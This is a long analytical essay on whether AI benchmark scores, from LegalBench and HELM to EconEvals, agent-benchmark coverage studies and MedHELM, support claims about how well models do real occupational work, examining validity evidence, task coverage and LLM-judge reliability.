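A low score on LegalBench could be more useful to the agency than a high one. A model that often misunderstands legal texts is a poor candidate for writing them, though a model can also score low because it used the wrong answer format.

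To test the stronger claim directly, the agency could give a model its requirements and ask for the whole contract. Contract lawyers could look for missing terms and contradictions, and record how long they took to fix the draft. The results would still fit HELM's grid. The scenario would be drafting an installation contract, and the metric could be the share of drafts that a lawyer would approve after an hour's editing. The choice of task and metric keeps LegalBench from supporting the claim, and a different choice could support it much better.

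### How often benchmark papers supply the evidence

Bean and colleagues examined how well the papers that introduce benchmarks justify their interpretations. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

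One reviewer answered a set of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark aimed to measure, its tasks, its metric and the claims its authors made. A second reviewer then sorted the answers into standard categories. The team reviewed a random sample of 46 papers twice. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

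| Finding | Share of papers | Premise it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% | Performance would recur |
| Chose questions only by random sampling | 7.0% | Performance would recur |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | Scenario represents an activity workers perform |
| Used only invented tasks | 28.5% | Scenario represents an activity workers perform |
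| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% | Score checks what the recipient needs |
| Gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to | 53.4% | All of them, depending on the evidence |

Some of these figures are less damning than they look, because exact matching is a good way to mark arithmetic and an invented task can be the best way to isolate one ability. But few of the benchmarks could support a claim about work without much more evidence.

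The most relevant question in Bean and colleagues' review was whether a paper compared its results with results from a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on medical exam questions with results from supporting doctors in practice. The main text reports a figure of 31.2%, but according to the appendix, only 23 papers, about 5%, made such a comparison. The higher figure apparently also includes 119 papers whose benchmarks the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Another 308 papers neither made the comparison nor had a benchmark considered realistic. A realistic task helps, but only the comparison can show whether performance on the test carries over to the job.

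More favourably for benchmark developers, the reviewers judged that 435 papers made claims consistent with their own definition of what they measured, and only 18 did not. A vague definition makes this standard fairly easy to meet, and nearly half of the definitions were contested. Still, the result suggests that much of the overreach happens later, when someone else reads a score for "reasoning" as a sign that a model can do the reasoning a particular job requires.

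*Measuring what Matters* covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses many benchmarks from companies and all of the more recent ones based on occupations. Its results are evidence about usual practice and can't settle whether any particular benchmark is sound. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes more harshly that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence for validity. On Messick's view, this conclusion is too sweeping, because a benchmark that is useless for one conclusion may be good evidence for another.

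### Benchmarks that claim to be general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise benchmarks that claim to measure a general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" has the same problem as the museum, because a finite collection of particular things cannot represent everything.

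Raji and colleagues discuss two influential benchmarks. ImageNet's creators described their huge set of labelled images as having the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of "the image world" available. GLUE's creators presented their set of language tasks as a step towards general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that benchmark developers mostly use whatever tasks and data are easily available, rather than deriving tasks from a theory of what seeing or understanding consists of. The paper cites an earlier complaint by the researcher Kiri Wagstaff that machine-learning researchers had spent years building better classifiers for irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

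Raji and colleagues do not object to benchmarks for specific, practical tasks. By 1976, the US government was using mock programs for jobs such as file management and word processing to help decide which computers to buy. Those tests represented functions that the buyer needed. A benchmark for an occupation could work similarly, and it has an advantage over one for "language understanding" because O*NET lists tasks to choose from.

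HELM lists its own gaps and doesn't claim to cover any occupation, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their priorities for filling those gaps are "deeply subjective". Anyone who turns a HELM score into a claim about lawyers or policy analysts adds a premise that they did not assert.

The reply only partly succeeds, because admitting that a benchmark leaves something out doesn't provide evidence about what it leaves out. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) praises HELM as one of the better large benchmarks and credits it with describing its own limits, but concludes that it still doesn't give a robust evaluation of models' capabilities. For example, HELM tested sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, with a single dataset. Many questions from one source can give a precise score for that source without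 showing how a model handles others.

The criticism applies more strongly to HELM Capabilities because it uses only one test per capability. Someone who sees only the leaderboard could easily mistake a score on graduate-level science questions for a measure of reasoning in general.

### From scores to a general ability, and from there to work

A benchmark might support a claim about work without testing the job's own tasks. Employers often hire graduates whose exams had little to do with the job because they assume the exams reflect an ability that will also help at work. If benchmark scores revealed an ability of this kind in models, an employer could infer something about how well a model would handle contracts from a test that contained none. The employer would first infer the ability from the scores, then infer performance at work from the ability.

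Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, investigates how to infer abilities from scores. The basic idea, which comes from psychology, is that if several tests measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Scores on these tests should also agree more closely with one another than with scores on a different subject, such as geography. If all the tests, geography included, agree equally with one another, the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

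Psychologists often analyse such patterns with a latent factor model, which treats each score as the product of a few hidden abilities plus some error:

*scores = loadings × abilities + error*

A loading measures how strongly a test depends on an ability. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so an apparent general ability may largely reflect their size. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier analysis of HELM's results for 29 models. They identified three abilities, but their statistical model fitted the data poorly, and the ability that explained the most variation had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

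Kearns therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", which adds a second equation:

*abilities = size effect × log(number of parameters) + whatever size doesn't explain*

Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability, in which very weak models score about as well as random guessing and gains level off as strong models approach full marks.

The data are scores from 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, answering questions about penguins in a table and tracking objects as people swap them. In the ordinary factor model, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles had in common. In Kearns's model, three abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of it. Kearns interprets these as roughly simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some intuition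 about meaning, and reasoning through many steps.

Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was an illusion produced by model size. The results support this less clearly than the thesis suggests. A version of the model with the S-shaped relationship but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change in the shape of the relationship seems to account for most of the difference. The abilities in Kearns's preferred model also still correlate with size. Adding size improved the model on measures that balance fit against complexity, which is a reason to include it, but this improvement doesn't show that no general ability exists.

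Kearns next tested whether the estimated abilities could predict performance on a new kind of puzzle. Kearns left out one of the 19 sets, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models on the missing set to learn how those abilities affected scores on that set. Kearns then predicted the scores of the strongest 20% and repeated the process for every set.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error (lower is better) |
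| --- | --- |
| Kearns's structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components, an established way of summarising scores | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the average advantage came from one set, on temporal sequences. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is reasonable evidence that scores on some puzzles help predict scores on others, but much weaker evidence that Kearns has found the right list of abilities.

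Even a better result would not have tested whether ability carries over to work, because the data include no work. Kearns acknowledges that the puzzles are contrived and that a multiple-choice test may be poor evidence of performance on open-ended tasks. The models also poorly represent those an employer would consider today. The leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025, and its creators explained that its tests didn't assess newer models' reasoning and agentic abilities.

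Testers can defend college entrance exams by comparing students' scores with their later grades. To defend an inference from a model's general ability to its performance at work, researchers would have to compare models' estimated abilities with how well they did on actual jobs. If those estimates reliably predicted which models drafted usable contracts, the agency would have a good reason to consult the estimates, even though the test included no contracts. Kearns's estimates have predicted scores on other puzzles, which is very little help to the agency in choosing a model to write its agreement with the heat-pump installer.

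## Whether the scenarios cover what occupations do

LegalBench is poor evidence about contracts partly because its questions cover so little of a lawyer's work. Researchers have started to measure how common this problem is by sorting benchmark questions into O*NET's categories. Using a score to support a claim about an occupation assumes that the scenario represents an activity workers perform and that the tested activities cover enough of the job. The researchers' results bear on both assumptions.

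### Where agent benchmarks concentrate

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Zora Wang, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks with the US labour market. Each benchmark tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total. The team sampled more than 10,000 of them, usually taking no more than about 300 from each benchmark.

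Claude 3.5 Sonnet then matched each sampled task to every relevant category in two lists from O*NET. One list sorts computer-based work by occupation. The other contains the 41 general activities at the top of O*NET's hierarchy, which the team calls skills. A request to implement bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm, goes under writing computer programs in the first list and "Working with Computers" in the second. Three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of the occupational matches and 93% of the skill matches. Most disagreements were about vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could count as media work or programming.

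The matches were concentrated in computing. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives the counts for three large groups of occupations (the last column is calculated from the two before it).

| Occupational group | Total annual pay | Matching benchmark tasks | US workers | Tasks per million workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical | $564 billion | 8,622 | 5.2 million | about 1,660 |
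| Office and administrative support | $870 billion | 3,186 | 18.2 million | about 175 |
| Management | $1,326 billion | 676 | 11.0 million | about 60 |

In Wan and colleagues' summary, 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations hold 3.5% of US jobs. The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, instead says that 92.4% of employment lies outside programming, which leaves 7.6%. Both figures could come from the same 5.2 million workers, who are about 3.5% of the roughly 150 million US jobs but 7.6% of 68 million. The 7.6% may therefore be a share of computer-based work alone. Benchmarks are heavily tilted towards computing on either figure.

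Programming's share of "benchmarking effort" mainly reflects how many benchmarks involve programming, because most large benchmarks contributed about 300 tasks regardless of their size. It doesn't measure money spent or researchers' time.

The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports that the study rated management as 88% digital and legal work as 70% digital, yet legal work accounts for well under 1% of the benchmark tasks. A lack of computer work in other fields therefore doesn't explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to benchmark developers preferring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. For example, a program can test whether code runs, but it may take a year to find out whether a manager's decision was good.

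The same imbalance appears among the skills. "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" dominate the benchmarks, although the team attributes only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment to them. Several skills that involve other people, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, have no benchmark tasks at all. The 43 benchmarks have at least one matching task for 56.5% of the computer-based work activities and 85.4% of the skills, which is a generous measure of coverage. The broadest benchmark, OpenAI's GDPval, takes its tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and covers 47.8% of the activities and 58.5% of the skills by the same measure.

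Coverage also depends on the length of the tasks. Zora Wang and colleagues took records of agents at work, split them into steps and counted the smallest ones. Finding an option in a travel website's menus is near the bottom of the resulting scale, and implementing a machine-learning algorithm, at 14 steps, is near the top. Outside computing, business and office work, most fields had few or no tasks with more than six steps. Agents succeeded much less often on the longer tasks, even in software. Those success rates will soon be out of date as agents improve, but if a field's benchmarks contain no long tasks, no score on them can show that a model handles long tasks in that field.

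The study leaves out single-step tests, which include most of HELM. According to the study, older benchmarks of simple questions already provide good coverage of many fields that have few agent tasks. The tilt towards programming undermines any inference from agents' average scores to their effect on the whole economy, but the lack of management tests does not matter to a software firm choosing a coding agent.

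### What a benchmark's label can hide

Zora Wang and colleagues write that "relevance alone does not imply representativeness". A benchmark can include many tasks relevant to an occupation and still miss the part of the work that an employer cares about.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that makes this easier to notice. The user describes what they want a model to do, and a language model writes three example test questions. The tool finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark collections, and another model removes those that are obviously off-topic. The user can then read the actual questions instead of relying on a benchmark's name.

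To see how evenly benchmarks cover a skill, the team chose 20 broad skills and wrote six versions of each that differed in only one respect. For code generation, they varied the programming language. When they searched for tests of writing a function, a model judge rated 87% of the returned items as relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A high "coding" score could therefore mostly reflect performance in Python, which is little help to a company that writes its software in Go. Relevance varied less between kinds of story, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction.

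These percentages describe only the items that a search returned, not every benchmark question about Go. Some of the variation may come from the search itself, although an ordinary keyword search showed the same trends. The relevance ratings are also rough. In a separate check, ten practitioners and the model judge gave similar average ratings for most kinds of request, but the practitioners were much stricter on one set (0.58 against 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1). The practitioners also often disagreed with each other, mostly about whether an item was fully or only partly relevant. The ratings are too rough to show whether benchmarks cover Rust better than JavaScript, but the gap between Python and Go is probably too large to be an artefact.

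Two tests with the same label can also rank models differently. Diddee and colleagues compared eight models on established benchmarks and on items their tool found for the same purpose. Some rankings stayed similar and others reversed. Models near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on sentence-completion items about it. In another case, two sets of items both involved "solving puzzles", but one involved counting coloured objects in a row and the other included a request for help from someone who had never done a crossword.

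An occupational label could mislead in the same way. The agency's policy analyst does "prepare research or technical reports on environmental issues." A benchmark category with that label might contain only fifty requests to tidy up a paragraph, and its score would still be reported as a score for preparing reports.

### How EconEvals turns O*NET into test questions

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* is the most ambitious attempt so far to build tests for O*NET's categories. Its test suite, EconEvals, starts from a list of what ought to be tested, as HELM did, but takes the list from O*NET, so each detailed work activity can serve as a scenario. Wan and colleagues first tried sorting questions by individual O*NET task, but this was less accurate and left too few conversations per task.

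The questions come from real conversations where possible. The procedure has six steps.

1. The team collected 4,499,105 public conversations between people and chatbots, mostly from free chat services and from a site where users compare models.
2. Checking each conversation against all 2,087 activities would have required 9.4 billion decisions. A similarity search therefore found the ten closest conversations for each O*NET task, and language models judged which were relevant. The team kept the 200 activities with the most relevant conversations.
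3. For every task under those 200 activities, a deeper search found the 300 closest conversations.
4. Language models decided over six rounds whether each conversation belonged in its category, with the cheapest model removing the easy cases first. They looked only at what the user had written, because the chatbot's long replies made them less accurate.
5. Another model removed homework, jokes and requests that a text-only chatbot could not answer. For each remaining conversation, a model picked out the one message most relevant to the activity.
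6. An activity received a benchmark if at least 50 questions remained.

This produced benchmarks for 143 activities, or 6.9% of the total, for less than $800. The team checked a sample of 50 matches and judged 91% correct.

Coverage is low partly because the search was limited to save money. A much wider and deeper search would find enough questions for an estimated 806 activities, or 38.6%, at about 300 times the cost. Even this estimate may be a little low, because it doesn't account for relevant conversations that the classifiers wrongly rejected. When the team checked 50 rejections, they agreed with only 73.4% of them. Still, even a thorough search of public conversations would probably leave most activities without a benchmark, because people can't supply examples of work they don't yet use chatbots for.

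Measures that sort conversations by activity also tend to put too many of them into generic activities that span many occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing measures based on chat logs with a national survey of workers. The finding is not about EconEvals in particular, whose classifiers do check individual tasks and occupations. But a message that asks for help with a report could come from a policy analyst, a student or a hobbyist, and the text often doesn't show which.

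For everything else, Wan and colleagues used synthetic questions. They invented a worker for each task, with an employer, a job title and years of experience, and had GPT-5-mini play that worker in an interview, because asking a model to write the questions directly had produced little more than reworded O*NET descriptions. The interviewer first asked for a prompt that had saved the worker 90% to 100% of the time the task takes. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checked whether someone in the occupation would really do what the prompt described and whether the prompt contained everything needed to answer it. If the prompt failed, the interviewer asked for one that saved less time, repeating this until one passed.

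The team now has questions for all 2,087 activities, which is an impressive increase in coverage. But an activity counts as covered whether the procedure accepts a prompt that does nearly all of a task or, after enough failures, one that saves about 1% of the time the task takes. A synthetic question about promoting conservation initiatives, for example, might ask for a whole campaign plan or for a better subject line on one email.

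Checking that a prompt contains everything needed to answer it also removes part of the work, such as finding the studies for a briefing. The check is sensible because a model can't fairly be marked on information it never had. But it creates the same difference between the test and the job for every activity, so adding more activities doesn't reduce that difference.

### What the 226 benchmarks show

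Wan and colleagues report results for 226 benchmarks with 50 questions each:

| Source of questions | Category | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | Detailed work activities | 143 |
| Synthetic | Detailed work activities | 40 |
| Synthetic | Occupations that are also in GDPval | 43 |

Half of the 40 synthetic activity benchmarks repeat activities that already had real questions, so the activity-level results cover 163 different activities, about 8% of O*NET's list. Questions exist for the other 92%, but the paper doesn't show how models perform on them.

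The team tested ten models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left out some expensive ones. All ten are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are now more useful for assessing the method than for assessing what AI can do. A model judge rated each answer on a five-point scale, from much worse to much better than the answer from a fixed reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini.

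A score of this kind is relative, like HELM's mean win rate, but it doesn't change when another model is added, because the reference is fixed. If o3-mini and another model both write briefings without sources, the other model wins if its briefing is clearer, even though a manager who needs sources can't use either one.

Models ranked similarly across activities, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b usually at the top. One model had a statistically clear lead in 37 of the 143 benchmarks with real questions, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b. The gaps between models were widest for advising and instructing, and narrowest for keeping records and verifying things.

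There are at least two explanations for the similar rankings. Some models may be better at most kinds of office work, or the judge may give higher scores to the same qualities everywhere, such as length and good organisation. Consistent rankings are convenient for someone who only wants to pick a model, because a general leaderboard would often lead to the same choice. They are much less useful for finding out which parts of a particular job a model can do, since the best model on an activity may still be bad at it.

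To test the synthetic questions, the team compared model rankings on real and synthetic versions of the same 20 activities. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With ten models, this means a model typically shifts by about two places between the two rankings. That is a reasonable result for questions that are so easy to produce, but a shift of two places can easily change which model an employer would buy.

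When the team compared synthetic benchmarks for those 20 activities with synthetic benchmarks for 20 different ones, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86, higher than the 0.67 between different kinds of question about the same activity. The source of the questions therefore seems to have affected the rankings more than the activity they were about. This weakens a synthetic score as evidence about a specific activity, and most of O*NET's activities have only synthetic questions.

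GDPval provides an outside check on EconEvals. Across the occupations they share, the average rank correlation was 0.67, the same value as the earlier, separate result. Wan and colleagues also compared EconEvals with general capability benchmarks as predictors of GDPval's scores. EconEvals matched or beat them in most cases, but only seven of the nine results were statistically significant.

This is encouraging, but ten models are very few for a correlation. For a single occupation, 0.67 would be barely significant at the 5% level. The 43 occupations are also not independent tests, because the same models appear in all of them and tend to rank in a similar order.

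EconEvals is far cheaper than GDPval. Its synthetic questions for the 43 occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, while the EconEvals team estimates that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000. The team has only low to medium confidence in that estimate, which is based on typical wages and reviewers' time and excludes the hours spent writing the tasks. Unlike EconEvals, though, GDPval paid for professionals to write tasks from their own work and for other people to review them, with about five reviewers per task on average.

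Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's published questions better than those in EconEvals and harder for leading models, partly because some require tools and web searches. They also say that GDPval's tasks are closer to what workers deliver, and give the example of "producing a legal brief rather than performing legal research". EconEvals therefore gives better evidence about the range of work, and GDPval about finished products. For the heating subsidies, a good result on an EconEvals activity would suggest that a model is worth trying on parts of the briefing, while a GDPval-style task could test whether it can produce the briefing itself.

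### Simulated time savings

EconEvals includes a second measure, *exposure*, because scores relative to o3-mini have no obvious economic meaning. Exposure estimates the share of a task's time that a language model could save. High exposure doesn't imply that workers will become more productive or lose their jobs. Earlier studies usually gave people or language models a list of AI capabilities and asked them how much each task could benefit. Wan and colleagues argue that such ratings overlook practical obstacles, and propose simulating the work instead.

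In the simulation, a language model again plays a worker in an interview. The worker describes their job, breaks a task into steps and estimates how long each step takes without AI. The worker then sees a sample prompt and a chatbot's actual response, and estimates how many minutes a chatbot with those abilities would save on each step. Another model removes steps that don't belong to the task. The team runs the process three times and uses the median.

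For a restaurant host who takes reservations, for example, the older method estimated that AI could save 80% to 100% of the time. The simulation estimated 0% to 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can draft a message to waiting customers but can't keep the waitlist or call anyone. The lower estimate seems more plausible, and readers can see where it came from and dispute it.

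The main result is that in 46.6% of 857 occupations, a chatbot could save at least 25% of the time on at least half of the tasks. The older method gave 68.7% for the same occupations. Both figures count each occupation equally, regardless of how many people it employs.

The 46.6% is easy to misread as the share of work that AI can do. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take equal time, and a chatbot saves exactly 25% of the time on five of them and none on the rest. The job would count towards the 46.6%, although the worker would save only 12.5% of the week. If the five tasks were rare, the saving would be smaller. A chatbot would save much more time in some of the other jobs counted, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many.

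In the simulation, the most common reason for a low estimate was that a task requires physical work. Other reasons included live interaction with people, constant monitoring, privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot can't reach. Unlike the need for physical work, the last two obstacles can be reduced without any advance in AI, because a company can change its rules on confidential data or connect a model to its records. The study covers only chatbots, so agents with access to company software may already have reduced some of these obstacles.

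The method's weakness is that a language model generates the steps of each job and almost all the numbers, including how long each step takes and how many minutes the chatbot saves. No worker checks the result. If the model produces a textbook description of a job, the simulation will include drafting a report but may omit the afternoon spent waiting for a colleague's figures.

Wan and colleagues compared their estimates with Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude. Of the tasks with noticeable use, 73.3% had predicted savings of at least 25%, which is some evidence for the estimates. But 79.4% of the tasks with predicted savings that large had little or no Claude use. The team reads this as untapped potential and compares it with other technologies that spread only once firms had changed how they worked. However, people may be using other companies' models for those tasks, or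 the predicted savings may be wrong, and the usage data can't show which explanation is right.

Surveys show more directly what workers do and how much time they believe they save. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in AI use between occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. Within most tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI, so people doing very similar work made different choices. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 38,375 US adults that summer. A third of workers said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Workers may misjudge their savings too, but these estimates at least come from people who have done the job.

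For the environmental agency, the simulation's list of steps may be more useful than its total. The analyst could add any missing steps for a briefing and replace the model's time estimates with actual times from the last few briefings. The agency would then have an estimate for its own work, which an average over 857 occupations can't provide.

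## MedHELM: scenarios drawn from the tasks of one profession

MedHELM, the medical extension of HELM, covers one field in depth, whereas EconEvals covers the whole economy with a few dozen questions per activity. It starts from a list of what people in hospitals and clinics do. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) published the full version in *Nature Medicine* as *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*. They wanted to get away from exam questions because models already score about 99% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and an earlier review had found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), which announced the first version, compares relying on exam scores to judging a driver by a written test on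 traffic rules.

### How clinicians checked the list of tasks

MedHELM sorts medical work into categories, subcategories and tasks. For example, the category "clinical note generation" contains the subcategory "documenting patient visits", which contains the task "generate visit progress notes". The team took its first tasks from the same review and worked with one clinician to arrange them into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and 5 categories. Because the review was about tests of language models, the list started from uses that researchers already had in mind for the models rather than from observation of doctors' daily work.

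Twenty-nine practising clinicians from 14 specialties then completed a survey that took about half an hour. In the first part, they assigned each of the 21 subcategories to one of the five categories, choosing the intended category 96.7% of the time. If everyone sorted all 21, that is about 20 mistakes in 609 placements.

This is good evidence that the labels are clear, but it would be hard to file "documenting patient visits" under anything except note generation. The 96.7% doesn't measure whether clinicians perform the tasks, how much time they spend on them, or whether the test questions resemble the tasks. Bedi and colleagues take it as a sign that the taxonomy captures how health professionals think about their work, which is a lot to infer from a sorting exercise. Stanford HAI describes the figure differently, as agreement with the task definitions.

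In the second part of the survey, which is more relevant to coverage, the clinicians rated how comprehensive the list was. They gave it 4.21 on average, where 5 meant that it covered all routine medical tasks. The team used their 107 comments to expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, so the rating applies to the shorter draft. According to the preprint (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), 26 of the 29 clinicians were from Stanford, so clinicians at a rural clinic might find other gaps.

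The finished list is the closest any HELM extension has come to describing a profession's work, but it doesn't describe a single occupation. Although physicians checked the list, it includes scheduling and billing, which it assigns to office staff. It also includes writing reports of operations and examinations, but not performing them. The list doesn't weight tasks by time or importance, so even if a model did all 121 perfectly, we couldn't say what share of a doctor's job it had done.

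### What the 37 benchmarks test

MedHELM has 37 scenarios, which it calls benchmarks. Nineteen already existed. The team reworked five from medical datasets that had not been used as benchmarks and created 13 new ones. Twelve of the new benchmarks use electronic health records. Another seven contain protected health information that researchers need permission to see. At least 19 of the 37 therefore draw on real patients' records, which is a large improvement on exam questions.

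Fourteen benchmarks are private, which makes it much less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Outsiders can't read those questions or check the marking, but they can submit a model for the team to test. The journal version added two benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, to the preprint's 35. Both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, which makes them slightly odd additions to a suite meant to look beyond exams.

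Every subcategory has at least one benchmark, and Bedi and colleagues describe this as full coverage. But 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one, and some of those benchmarks have little to do with the tasks listed in their subcategory.

| Subcategory | Some of its tasks | Its only benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling resources and staff | Schedule staff; manage inventory and equipment | Read a palliative care note and say whether the patient is eligible for a hospice |
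| Recording research processes | Assist with grant writing; plan statistical analyses | Read a patient's note and say whether they had a further transplant |
| Conducting literature research | Screen studies for a review; identify research gaps | Answer yes, no or maybe to a question about one abstract |
| Recording procedures | Write reports of operations | Write "a reasonable treatment plan", which the jury can compare with a surgeon's account of the operation |

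A model could get full marks for scheduling staff without being given a rota. The hospice question may well be useful to a hospital, and the score fairly measures how well a model answers it, but the question shouldn't be listed under staff scheduling. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that having so few benchmarks in most subcategories limits the conclusions they can draw, but the mismatch between some benchmarks and their labels is a separate problem.

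### From a doctor's visit to a score

Writing a visit note is one of the tasks that MedHELM's benchmarks match more closely. The task "generate visit progress notes" falls under "documenting patient visits", which has three benchmarks. One of them, ACI-Bench, has 120 doctor-patient conversations, each with a note written by a clinician.

In one of these, the doctor greets a patient called Andrew and says, "I'd like to tell dax a little bit about you," referring to DAX, software that listens to visits and drafts notes. The model is prompted to summarise the conversation as a clinical note with four sections: history of present illness, physical exam, results, and assessment and plan. The clinician's note describes a 59-year-old man with an upper respiratory infection and a history of depression, type 2 diabetes and hypertension.

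OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then act as judges. Each receives the conversation, the model's note and the clinician's note, and rates the model's note from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity. The score is the mean of the nine ratings. The nine models' final scores on ACI-Bench, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.78 for Llama 3.3 to 0.92 for DeepSeek R1.

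Because the score averages accuracy, completeness and clarity, high ratings on two of them can offset a dangerous fault in the third. If a note left out a patient's penicillin allergy and all three judges gave it 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 5 for clarity, it would score 4.33 out of 5. Clarity makes up a third of the score but does little to separate good notes from bad ones, since the three judges' average clarity ratings across MedHELM's open-ended benchmarks were between 4.74 and 4.97.

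The test also makes the job easier in some ways. A doctor who knows software is listening may say aloud what they would otherwise only see or think. Without that narration, the model would have to leave the physical exam section blank or invent findings.

### How far the jury agrees with clinicians

The first version of MedHELM used automatic measures of similarity to compare models' texts with reference answers. On 10 of the 12 open-ended benchmarks, the best and worst models were less than 0.07 apart on BERTScore, one of these measures. Stanford HAI suspected that BERTScore didn't distinguish good medical writing from bad, and the jury replaced the automatic measures.

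To check it, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three criteria, and at least two clinicians rated each answer. The table shows agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ROUGE-L measures overlapping wording, and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning.

| Answers | Jury with clinicians | Clinicians with one another | ROUGE-L with clinicians | BERTScore with clinicians |
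| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit notes (31) | 0.305 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.250 |
| Replies to patients' questions (25) | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.343 | 0.668 |
| Both together | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.361 | 0.441 |

Bedi and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where the jury agrees with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agree with each other. The rows above are less reassuring. On visit notes, the jury agrees with clinicians less well than they agree with each other, and less well than a simple count of shared wording does. All of these estimates are very uncertain because they rest on so few answers. The 95% confidence interval for the jury on visit notes runs from 0 to 0.67, which is too wide to show whether the jury grades notes as well as a clinician or worse.

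The bottom row also favours the jury because it compares the jury with the average of several clinicians' ratings, but compares clinicians with one another in pairs. An average is less noisy than one clinician's rating and therefore easier to agree with.

Before calculating agreement, the team adjusted the ratings to remove differences in how generous each rater was. This is sensible for ranking models, but it means the check doesn't test whether a 4.5 from the jury means the same as a 4.5 from a clinician, which a clinic would want to know before setting a minimum score.

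All three judges are also among the nine models tested. To check whether the choice of judges mattered, the team repeated the grading with what it calls all seven possible three-judge combinations. No number of judges gives exactly seven groups of three, but three judges can form seven juries of one, two or three members, so the team probably used only the original three. The rankings from the different juries were usually similar, with correlations above 0.8 on 12 of the 13 open-ended benchmarks. This is evidence that no single judge decided the results, though it doesn't rule out a preference that all three share.

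### Results by category

The nine models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. They were already old when the paper appeared, and current models are far more capable.

DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first with mean win rates of 66%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 63%. (In the preprint, o3-mini had 64%.) Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was last with 23%. Average scores differ more between categories than between the leading models.

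| Category | Benchmarks | Graded by the jury | Lowest and highest model average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0 | 0.53–0.63 |

Models score higher on writing notes than on administration. Bedi and colleagues suggest that writing suits language models and that administrative work may involve data they never saw in training. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap may also reflect the different measures used. The jury graded every note-writing benchmark and no administrative one, and, as on HELM Capabilities, judges' ratings and shares of correct answers aren't directly comparable. The two categories with the highest scores are also the ones where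 the jury did most of the grading.

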